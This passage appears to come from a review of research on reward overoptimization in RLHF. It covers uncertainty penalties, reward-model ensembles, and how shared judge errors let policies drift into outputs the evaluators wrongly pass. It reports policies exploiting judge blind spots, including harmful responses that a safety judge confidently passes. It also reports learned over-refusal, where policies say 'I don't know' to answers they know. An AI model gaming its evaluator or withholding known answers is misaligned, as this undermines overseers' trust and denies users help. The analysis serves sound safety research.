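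None of these policies was rewarded for uncertainty itself, so selection for high scores is enough to explain why they moved toward uncertain outputs. But part of the rise in uncertainty may be harmless, because a policy that is really improving also writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Training a policy on the reference reward itself would show how much uncertainty rises when the score has no errors to exploit. The penalized runs partly substitute for that control. Holding uncertainty down also kept the reference reward from falling, which suggests that the uncertain outputs caused the fall in the unpenalized runs. However, the penalized policy also moved less from its starting point while reaching a higher reference reward, so the penalty may have worked partly by slowing the policy down.

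Zhai and colleagues also give a reason why the usual KL penalty isn't enough. The penalty is never negative on average, but it can be negative for a single answer. If the policy has become less likely than the starting model to write some bad answer, the KL term adds to that answer's reward. If the policy then samples the answer and the reward model overrates it, the KL term does nothing to stop the optimizer from reinforcing it.

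### Penalties on disagreement

An ensemble's scores, R₁ to R_k, can become a single reward in several ways. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (R_i-R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The first averages the scores, the second takes the lowest, and the third subtracts λ times their variance from the average. Suppose λ is 0.5 and five reward models score two answers as follows.

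| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Averaging ranks B above A, but one member's low score for B is enough for both penalties to rank A first. A is the better choice if the other four members' high scores for B are mistakes, and the worse choice if the low score is the mistake.

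Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. Their main experiments used five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, that differed only in their random seeds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the reference. In some experiments they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate the disagreement among human raters.

When the reward was used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case and variance rules never led to overoptimization, while plain averaging did if the labels were noisy. The final reference reward was about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. With PPO, the penalties reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model,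 stopping overoptimization took a KL coefficient 20 times as large and produced a noticeably worse policy.

### A confidence region instead of an ensemble

Large reward models are expensive to run in fives. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty from one reward model, in a method they call AdvPO. The last step in such a model multiplies a list of numbers *e*(*x*, *y*), which represents the prompt and the answer, by a list of learned weights φ. The preference data pin down some of these weights well and others badly. The uncertainty of an answer's score is

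$$U=b\,\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i} e_i e_i^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over the answers in the training data, *b* sets how cautious the estimate is, and λ is now a constant that keeps *M* invertible.

Suppose the reward model represents each answer as two numbers, and the training data consist of 99 answers represented as (1, 0). With λ at 1, a new answer represented as (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1*b*. An answer represented as (0, 1) has an uncertainty of *b*, because it depends entirely on a weight that the data never tested. The formula thus measures distance from the training data as the reward model represents it. The guarantee behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, so in practice the formula is an approximation.

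AdvPO could subtract *U* from each answer's score, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic. It assumes the worst about every answer separately, even when no single set of weights could be wrong about all of them at once. AdvPO instead looks for one set of weights, within the confidence region around the learned weights φ̂, that makes the policy's outputs as a whole look worst. It then improves the policy against those weights:

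$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M\le b}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\phi^{\top}e(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{\top}e(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term subtracts the score of a set of acceptable reference answers, y_ref, so that the policy can still gain by moving toward them. The inner minimum has an exact solution, a penalty of

$$b\,\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}$$

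where *g* is the average representation of the policy's outputs minus that of the reference answers. To see how this differs from a separate penalty, let half the policy's outputs be (0, 1) and half (0, −1), and let the reference answers average (0, 0). Separately, each output costs *b*. Jointly they cost nothing, because any error in the second weight that overrates one half underrates the other by the same amount.

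Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the resulting policies. AdvPO's summaries beat those of ordinary PPO in 75 per cent of comparisons and lost in 18 per cent. In dialogue, AdvPO won 31 per cent and lost 20 per cent, with the rest tied. Much of the gain on summaries seems to have come from the reference answers. AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74 per cent to 17, but it beat PPO with reference answers and no measure of uncertainty by only 55 to 39.

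### Penalties derived from a distribution over rewards

Coste and colleagues offered their rules as sensible options and tuned λ by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over what the reward might be, and imagine an adversary who may shift that distribution toward lower rewards but pays for each shift in KL divergence. The adversary's best choice leaves the answer with an effective reward of

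$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If β is very large, shifting costs too much and the effective reward is the mean. If β is close to zero, shifting is free and the effective reward is the lowest score in the ensemble. In between, when the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance rule with λ fixed at 1/(2β). For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty, so λ needs no tuning. The variance penalty also exactly cancels the effect of normally distributed errors on an ideal policy, which enlarged the uncertain region in the earlier calculation.

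However, five scores often do not look normally distributed, and the short formula can then be very inaccurate. For answer B, whose scores were 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the two versions give these results:

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −6.00 |

When β is 0.25, the short formula gives the answer a score four points below the lowest score from any ensemble member. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71 per cent for five members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the short formula as a default because the exact one is sensitive to outliers when β is small.

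The derivation doesn't establish that pessimism is correct. Averaging over the possible rewards, with no adversary, gives the same expression with the signs reversed, so uncertainty *adds* σ²/(2β) to the reward. Developers choose the penalty because they fear exploitation. Hahami and colleagues trained no policies. They say the variance term is useful only if it tracks the reward model's actual epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary training harms that calibration because it records a preference as the same label whether the rater was 51 or 99 per cent sure.

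### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The main experiments use a small grid in which an agent should walk to a goal worth 10 points. Certain squares are traps that pay an observed reward of 4 each time the agent enters, although the true objective penalizes them. With the paper's settings, the agent ranks its possible moves by

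$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

Here μ is the estimated value of a move, σ_m is the disagreement among five value estimates that the agent learns, and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated annotators. So a trap worth 4 points with a total uncertainty of 1 counts as 2 points.

An ordinary agent ended up entering the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting the reward according to its uncertainty reduced visits by 93.7 per cent. The observed return fell from 57.8 to 9.1, while the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0. Singha also tested an agent that estimated uncertainty without discounting the reward. This made little difference, with visits falling only to between 13 and 15 per episode.

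Some of this success came from the test's design. Singha programmed one simulated annotator to score much more noisily at the traps than elsewhere, so the annotators disagreed exactly where the reward was wrong. Real annotators may agree about a misleading output. When the agent discounted only for its own uncertainty and not for annotator disagreement, visits to the traps fell to about 4, which is better evidence for the method.

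The loss of reward is also larger than it first appears. The observed return is low partly because the agent no longer collects trap rewards. But a true return of −4.0 is what an agent would get by walking for all 40 steps without reaching either the trap or the goal, since each step deducts 0.1 points. On a larger grid, where discounting cut trap visits by 93.6 per cent, the agent averaged 1.23 points, while a direct walk to the goal would have earned about 8. Singha describes the agent as eventually reaching the goal, but these figures don't show whether it learned the task or mostly learned to avoid the traps.

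Another weakness of division is that it pulls negative values up toward zero. A move worth −4 with a total uncertainty of 1 counts as −2, so among bad options the rule steers toward the uncertain ones. Subtracting a penalty does not have this problem.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Every ensemble penalty relies on at least one member objecting to a bad output. Suppose all five reward models give an answer 2.5 when it is really worth −1. There is no disagreement to penalize, so the mean, the worst case and the variance rule all give it 2.5, and it beats both A and B from the earlier table. In general, each member's score can be split into three parts:

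$$R_i(y)=R^{*}(y)+c(y)+d_i(y)$$

where R* is the true reward, *c* is an error common to all members and d_i is the member's own error. Disagreement depends only on the d_i. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) puts it, disagreement is "blind to an error shared by all judges". A penalty on disagreement discourages outputs with large individual errors and leaves the reward for common errors in place.

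Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much it matters whether errors are unique to one reward model or shared across models. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, which also changed the sample of text each one saw. They then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds, for a total of 25. These reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Once the policy's outputs moved away from that data, reward models with different pretraining disagreed far more than those with the same pretraining.

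The most useful ensembles were those whose members were pretrained separately. When the reward was used to pick the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's 90 per cent of the time with such an ensemble, compared with 87.3 per cent when the members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent with a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, separately pretrained ensembles also overoptimized least often, though a judge with no exposure to the preference data found more reward hacking than the main reference model did. LoRA ensembles take less compute than separate pretraining, and *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which they were less prone to reward hacking than ensembles whose members differed only in a final linear layer.

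How the ensemble members were made mattered more than how their scores were combined. Plain averaging usually did as well as subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, and taking the minimum did worse. This conflicts with Coste's results, in which the penalties clearly beat averaging when labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences instead of labels from a reference model, so their members may have shared more errors, which no way of combining scores can remove.

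Eisenstein and colleagues had to make the reward models' scores comparable before taking a minimum or median. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so one model may score a pair of answers 1 and 2 while another that agrees with it completely scores them 4 and 5. The minimum would then always come from the first model and ignore the second. To give the models a common baseline, the researchers added a training term that pulls the average of each pair of scores toward zero.

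Ensembles with separate pretraining still had blind spots. The researchers found five habits that policies developed because every member approved of them:

- A dialogue policy put about half its answers in list form. Only about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the posts.
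- News summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which gave them fewer details to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to ensembles detecting uncertainty better in some regions than in others. Members disagree about close cases, near the line between good and bad answers, but far from the training data they may all extend the same trend, such as the preference for length that Gao and colleagues described. The ensemble then looks confident. A policy can get a higher reward by moving from the close cases into this region, so training leads to outputs that the ensemble scores confidently but wrongly.

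A distance-based measure, such as AdvPO's, should do better on summaries far longer than any in the training data. It is less likely to catch the lists, because lists make up 8 per cent of the training data and any new one resembles some of those. Only the share of lists is unusual.

Different kinds of model can also make the same errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four models from four developers, and one of the models was the policy itself. The policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

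### Good answers that are merely unfamiliar

A penalty also lowers the score of good outputs whose value the reward model estimates with high uncertainty. Suppose a familiar answer has an estimated value of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unusual one has an estimated value of 3 with a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting half the variance leaves 1.88 for the familiar answer and 1 for the unusual one. If both estimates are right, training will make the unusual answer rarer even though it is worth one point more.

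Zhai and colleagues suggest that their penalized policy ended with a lower proxy reward because it explored less among unfamiliar outputs, both good and bad. They list excessive caution about good outputs as a limitation. Singha found that a very strong discount discouraged the agent from exploring at all.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty when picking the best of several answers, and gives the conditions a penalty must meet to avoid this drawback. The penalized score must not exceed the true reward, and must be close to it for good answers. So the penalty has to be large for overrated answers and small for good ones, even those that look unusual. A penalty based on distance from the training data meets these conditions only if unusual answers are usually overrated.

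Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's joint penalty is less conservative than penalizing each answer separately. Their experiments support this less clearly. AdvPO's summaries beat those of a policy that used the same measure of uncertainty with separate penalties by 67 to 30, but AdvPO also had the reference answers, which by themselves made a large difference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself cautious by fine-tuning it to give lower scores. A policy trained on this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, so a cautious reward doesn't have to keep a policy close to its starting point.

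In all these experiments, penalties taught policies to avoid the measured uncertainty, which helps only as far as the measure tracks the reward model's errors. The measure may rise during training without tracking them. Before Zhai and colleagues diversified their LoRA ensemble, its uncertainty grew so fast early in training that it hardly separated the good outputs of that stage from later, overoptimized ones. When Zhang and colleagues tried three smaller reward models on summaries, the models' disagreement did not rise steadily with the error, and using five did not fix this.

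In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, by contrast, a judge's probabilities stayed accurate as the policy's answers changed. The researchers checked the probabilities on 25,600 answers from each training run, using an answer key that the judge never saw. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat. An uncertainty penalty can correct little when a score stays this accurate on the policy's own outputs.

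## Experiments in which the judge's doubt changes the reward

An uncertainty penalty depends on someone's estimate of where the reward model is unreliable. Some judges give their verdict as a probability that reflects their own doubt, and developers can build that probability into the reward. They can use the probability itself as the reward, round it to a yes or a no, give no reward unless it is very high, or send the doubtful cases to a second judge. Two studies from November 2026 compared such rewards and tracked how the policies responded. One looked at harmful outputs that a judge wrongly passes, and the other at correct answers that a judge wrongly rejects.

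### A safety judge with a confidence gate

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to stop complying with harmful requests. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev read each request and response and estimated the probability *p* that the response was harmful. On harmful requests, which made up 40 per cent of the prompts, the policy's reward was 1 − *p*. On borderline and ordinary requests, the reward was higher the less the response looked like a refusal, so refusing everything would have lowered the policy's reward on those requests.

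The judge's confidence in a verdict is

$$c=\max(p,\,1-p)$$

and the gate sits at 0.93. A response with *p* between 0.07 and 0.93 counts as doubtful and can go to a second judge, the *delegate*. All other responses keep Jev's verdict. Lee and colleagues picked 0.93 because it was the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were right at least 95 per cent of the time on 100 labelled examples.

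Before any training, they compared Jev with human labels on 1,609 responses. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones (11.2 per cent) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Its calibration error was only 0.014, because most of the responses were harmless and 30 misses barely affect an average over the whole set. Raising the gate to 0.99 would have cut the misses to 1.9 per cent of the harmful responses, but sent 63 per cent of all responses to the delegate instead of 19 per cent. A newer version of Jev confidently passed 29 of the harmful responses on the same test.

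In most training runs, the gate did not affect the reward. The researchers used it afterwards to separate the harmful outputs it would have questioned or caught from those it would have let through. Only one condition sent doubtful responses to a delegate during training, which limits what the study can show about gates.

### Concentration and escape

Lee and colleagues tracked passed harm with two numbers. The *share* is the percentage of harmful responses that the judge confidently passes. The *amount* is the percentage of all responses to harmful requests that are both harmful and confidently passed. The two are linked by

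$$\text{amount}=\text{harmful rate}\times\text{share}$$

These numbers cannot come from Jev's own verdicts, so a separate safety model, Qwen3Guard, labelled all 76,800 responses in each run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as a second check. The table uses Qwen3Guard's labels to compare the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 for two runs of the Llama policy under each reward.

| Reward on harmful requests | Harmful rate | Share passed | Amount passed |
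|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Jev's yes or no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Jev's yes or no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |
| Probability, with a delegate for doubtful cases, run 1 | 11.1% → 14.3% | 14.2% → 18.1% | 1.58% → 2.59% |
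| Probability, with a delegate for doubtful cases, run 2 | 15.0% → 11.6% | 11.0% → 19.6% | 1.65% → 2.27% |

The first row is the main run. Out of 10,000 responses to harmful requests, about 1,030 were harmful early on, and Jev confidently passed 148 of those. Later about 300 were harmful, and Jev confidently passed 54. The number of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell by 64 per cent while the rest fell by 72 per cent, so the ones it passed became a larger share of a much smaller total. Lee and colleagues call this *concentration*. They use *escape* only for a rise in the number of harmful responses confidently passed, which would mean that the policy is producing more harm that the judge misses.

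When Jev's probability was the reward, the amount of harm in the judge's blind spot fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The runs covered both policies, two versions of Jev and several training settings. The share of remaining harm that was in the blind spot rose in nine runs, because training removed harm more slowly there than elsewhere. The rising share therefore doesn't show that harm was moving into the blind spot.

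Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study evaluators that only accept or reject answers, and define the share as the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. This share can mislead in the opposite direction, because it can fall while accepted errors make up more of the output. If an evaluator first accepts half of a policy's answers, and 10 per cent of those are wrong, accepted errors make up 5 per cent of the output. If it later accepts 90 per cent, and 8 per cent of those are wrong, they make up 7.2 per cent. Moya and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator's verdicts are the only feedback in the record of a training run, even a complete record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore could not have told from Jev's scores alone whether harm was escaping, and needed labels from outside.

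### The same judge with its doubt rounded off

In the yes-or-no condition, the policy earned 1 whenever Jev put the probability of harm below one half and 0 otherwise. With the same judge, passed harm now rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in the two runs. In the second run, it nearly doubled even though the total harmful rate fell by a third. HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, would not have exposed the problem, because both yes-or-no policies looked safer on it than the untrained Llama model. They complied with 16 and 17 per cent of its requests, compared with 29 per cent for the untrained model.

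Part of the reason is that GRPO has no basis for favouring any answer in a group when all the scores are equal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, points out that such ties happen easily when only two scores are possible. With the Llama policy, all eight answers to a harmful request earned the same reward in 92 per cent of groups when the reward was yes-or-no, and in 70 to 75 per cent when it was the probability.

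An example suggests why this would favour harmful responses that Jev passes in particular. Suppose a group contains seven refusals, to which Jev gives a 1 per cent chance of harm, and one confident miss, a harmful response to which it gives only 6 per cent. The probability reward is 0.99 for each refusal and 0.94 for the miss. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, this small gap becomes an advantage of about −2.6 for the miss and +0.4 for each refusal. Under the yes-or-no reward, all eight responses get 1, so none is pushed up or down. In a group where Jev catches some other responses, however, the miss gains probability under both rewards, just as a refusal does. The yes-or-no reward therefore sometimes reinforces confident misses and never discourages them, whereas the probability reward can discourage them because it preserves small differences in Jev's doubt about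 the responses it passes. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The evidence for escape is also narrow. Lee and colleagues tested the yes-or-no reward only on the Llama policy, in two runs. With a yes-or-no verdict from a different judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, passed harm also rose on Llama, but not significantly, and it fell on Qwen. When they split the Llama results by topic after the fact, the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health requests, which were about a tenth of the harmful requests. Measured by the second reference, gpt-oss, passed harm also rose overall but did not change significantly on those topics.

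Using the judge's probability as the reward does not guarantee safety either. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, the share of unsafe responses stayed flat by Qwen3Guard's labels. By gpt-oss's labels it rose in both runs, and the rise in one of them, from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent, was significant. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 late responses behind that rise as unsafe. Either gpt-oss was too strict or the policy had found outputs that both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard miss, and no human checked which.

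### Sending doubtful cases to a second judge

In theory, escalation gives a policy an incentive to replace harmful outputs the judge is unsure about with ones it confidently passes. The amount of harm passed rose in both Llama runs with a delegate and fell in both Qwen runs, but all of these changes were within the range of chance. The only direct test of whether an active gate drives a policy toward such confident misses is therefore inconclusive.

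On Llama, however, delegation led to more refusals of harmless requests that merely look suspicious. The trained policies refused 50 and 39 per cent of a set of these requests, compared with 26 and 16 per cent without the delegate. Lee and colleagues also checked the delegate, gpt-4o-mini, against human labels for responses in the doubtful band. It caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses but also flagged 58 per cent of the harmless ones.

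Those labels came from two annotators, who read 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two runs with the probability reward. The final labels marked as harmful 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed. The delegate would never have seen these during training, so the researchers showed them to it afterwards, and it caught none. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same single response.

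Ten cases are few, and the human labels are unreliable. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 10 misses had a harmful label from both annotators. Some of this blind spot may therefore consist of borderline cases, where the doubt is partly aleatoric and even a stronger judge would have no clear answer to find. The audit also suggests that the reference models flag too many responses as harmful. The final labels marked only 13 per cent of the responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as harmful, and Lee and colleagues estimate that the reference models overstate confident misses sevenfold to ninefold. The fall in passed harm survives this correction if the overstatement stayed constant during training, but the audit covered only the last 50 steps, so it cannot establish that.

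### Blind spots that judges share

Other judges miss much of what Jev misses. In the test before training, Jev confidently missed 30 cases. Two open safety classifiers, set to delegate as often as Jev, confidently missed 15 and 16 of those. If the first classifier's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have confidently missed about 3.

Judges also share errors outside safety. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave Jev and three language-model judges 5,003 grading decisions that humans had also made, on material such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, showed a similar pattern (86.5 against 47.9 per cent). Sending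 the unsure cases to a language model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the human decisions to choose the threshold. Some of the shared errors may reflect different grading conventions, because most of the judges graded more harshly than the human raters did.

A standard formula converts the overlap into an effective number of independent judges. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their verdicts carry about as much information as

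$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from open models, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. More accurate judges overlapped more. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on a general test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. On a set of safety comparisons the correlation was 0.60 and average accuracy only 71 per cent. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones brought in more independent information. Compared with the majority of the three leading models alone, the mixed panel's majority was slightly less accurate on the general test set and slightly more accurate on the safety comparisons.

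The formula also means that enlarging the panel has limited benefit, because the effective number of judges never exceeds 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to these shared errors. The problem may also grow, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

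These measurements used fixed sets of outputs. Shared errors matter more during training, because the policy moves toward whatever the judges accept. Zhou's policy learned to satisfy its judge on mathematics. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only when all of them agreed, still passed 55 per cent of the wrong answers that this training had produced. Training the policy against the panel did not help.

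### A policy that learns not to answer

A judge can also doubt good outputs. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) did 814 training runs with the same two base models as Lee and colleagues. The model either answered a short factual question or said "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" received 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance exceeded one half.

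The judges were language models that were given the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and output a probability that the answer was right. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the main judge accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. To teach abstention, Yue and Vance raised the cut-off until the judge accepted only about 35 per cent. For the Llama policy, an answer then needed a probability above 0.98 to be accepted. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so that answer was rejected.

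About 83 per cent of the untrained Llama model's answers were right, so a judge that accepts only 35 per cent must reject at least 58 per cent of the right ones, even if it accepts no wrong ones. The judge's doubts determine which right answers it rejects. Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as a defunct empire. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

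Yue and Vance then asked the trained policy about 270 other former states. Before training, Llama could name 187 of these capitals. Afterwards it responded "I don't know" for 98 per cent of them, while still answering nearly every question about 65 present-day countries. When trained with an answer key instead, it lost only 2 per cent of the former-state capitals. Yue and Vance also trained with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall rate of "I don't know", and found that strictness alone explained about half of the loss.

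When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy gave the right answer for 94 per cent of the capitals it had refused, so it had retained the information. A developer who watched only the overall figures would have missed the change, because across all datasets, policies trained by strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for those trained with random rejections.

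Using a jury of five judges did not solve the problem. Its majority vote told right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but when Yue and Vance made it equally strict, it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. After training with this jury, the Qwen policy refused to name 85 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy 95 per cent. The judges tended to doubt the same answers. On the dataset with the capital questions, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three main judges also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases. Yue and Vance did not train with a more lenient jury.

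### Twelve verdicts

To check that these few rejections were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with fixed verdicts copied from a judge. They set the verdicts on the 12 correct answers by hand and left the rest essentially unchanged. The table gives the percentage of known former-state capitals, none of them in the training data, that the policies refused. The strict grader's verdicts come from a judge that accepts 35 per cent of answers, and the lenient grader's come from one that accepts as many as the answer key does.

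| Grader | Rejected of the 12 | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Lenient | 0 | 5% | Not tested |
| Lenient | 12 | 90% | Not tested |

The lenient case is more worrying for developers. Those policies said "I don't know" to only 6 to 8 per cent of new questions overall, yet 12 verdicts raised their refusal rate on questions about the capitals of former states from 5 to 90 per cent. Each figure averages only two or three runs, and one of the two strict Llama runs with no rejections still stopped answering 54 per cent of the capital questions.

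Four rejections out of 12 are enough because Llama got the other five of the 17 former-state questions wrong, and a strict grader rejects nearly all wrong answers. With the four rejections added, the grader accepts about 8 of the 17 answers, or 47 per cent, which is just below the rate at which answering earns more reward than declining. If the policy treats the 17 questions as one kind, it then does better to decline them all. This account is rough, since policies can also group questions in other ways.

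A theory of GRPO updates helps explain how so few examples can affect so many questions. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, write the effect of one training step on a question *j* as approximately

$$\Delta x_j\approx\eta\sum_i P_i\,\langle\nabla x_i,\nabla x_j\rangle$$

In Yue and Vance's setting, *x* would be the log-odds that the policy answers instead of declining, and η the step size. P_i is the push from training question *i*, positive if answering earned more reward than declining and negative if it earned less. The last term is large when the parameter changes that affect question *i* also affect question *j*. If questions about former states share many parameters with each other and fewer with questions about present-day countries, the effect of rejections on questions about former states will spread mostly to other questions about former states. Yue and Vance did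 not measure these terms, so this is an interpretation.

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments show that a policy can also learn to prefer what the evaluator cannot check. In one task, a model decides whether a program has a bug. It can report a bug and give an input that triggers it, which a checker can test, or it can declare the program correct, which the checker cannot confirm and always rewards. If declaring the program correct earns *b*, a working bug report earns *r*, and the model's reports work with probability *p*, then reporting earns more on average on buggy programs when *pr* exceeds *b*. No run above this threshold ended with the model mainly declaring programs correct, while most runs clearly below it did. Rewarding bug reports too heavily also caused errors. When *pr* was three times *b*, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy, because their learned preference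 for reporting bugs had spread to correct programs.

### What spreads and what stays

Only some of the judge errors that a policy exploits in training carry over to new questions. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the policy mostly memorised which wrong answer its judge accepted for each question. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. The researchers also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35 per cent of wrong answers, using a formula that no policy could detect from the text. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 per cent of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36 per cent on new ones, which is the rate expected by chance.

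Errors tied to a visible feature of the question or answer had a different effect. Training with a grader that favoured long wrong answers made answers to new questions longer in all 8 runs. The judges' rejections of right answers also tended to fall on visible kinds of question. Besides questions about the capitals of former states, Yue and Vance found a second kind, which asks what country something is in. Policies trained by strict judges refused 83 per cent of new examples that Llama had known, compared with 42 per cent after training with equally strict random rejections and 3 per cent after training with the answer key.

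A policy generalises from its evaluator's mistakes only when a feature of the question or answer predicts them. Without such a feature, the evaluator can make many mistakes in the policy's favour on the training set without teaching it anything it can use elsewhere. Predictable mistakes may be harder to notice if they make the policy withhold good answers instead of producing bad ones.

A model can learn to abstain without a judge's doubts. Yue and Vance also rewarded each policy for giving the answer that at least 20 of 32 samples from its untrained version agreed on, and for abstaining when there was no such answer. These policies scored 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than policies trained with an answer key, and refused only 9 to 11 per cent of the questions about former-state capitals. For one pairing of model and dataset, the gap was 3.4 points because the untrained model was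 often confident and wrong.

### Drift, a learned rule and strategy

Selection is enough to explain what Lee and colleagues observed. Harmful responses that Jev labelled harmful scored low and became rare. Those it confidently labelled harmless scored almost as well as refusals and declined more slowly, and they became more common when the yes-or-no reward removed the remaining difference in score. This could happen without the policy representing Jev or its gate, and the gate was not part of the reward in the runs with the clearest results. The results fit drift, but the researchers did not run the tests that would rule out a learned rule.

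Yue and Vance's policies learned an avoidance rule triggered by a visible feature of the question. The rule persisted on new questions with no judge present, and changing the verdicts on 12 answers was enough to create or largely remove it. The policies also applied it more broadly than their judges did. Llama refused to give 62 to 95 per cent of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. However, the policy trained with one judge refused only 5 per cent of questions about present-day countries, although that judge rejected 46 per cent of Llama's correct answers to them.

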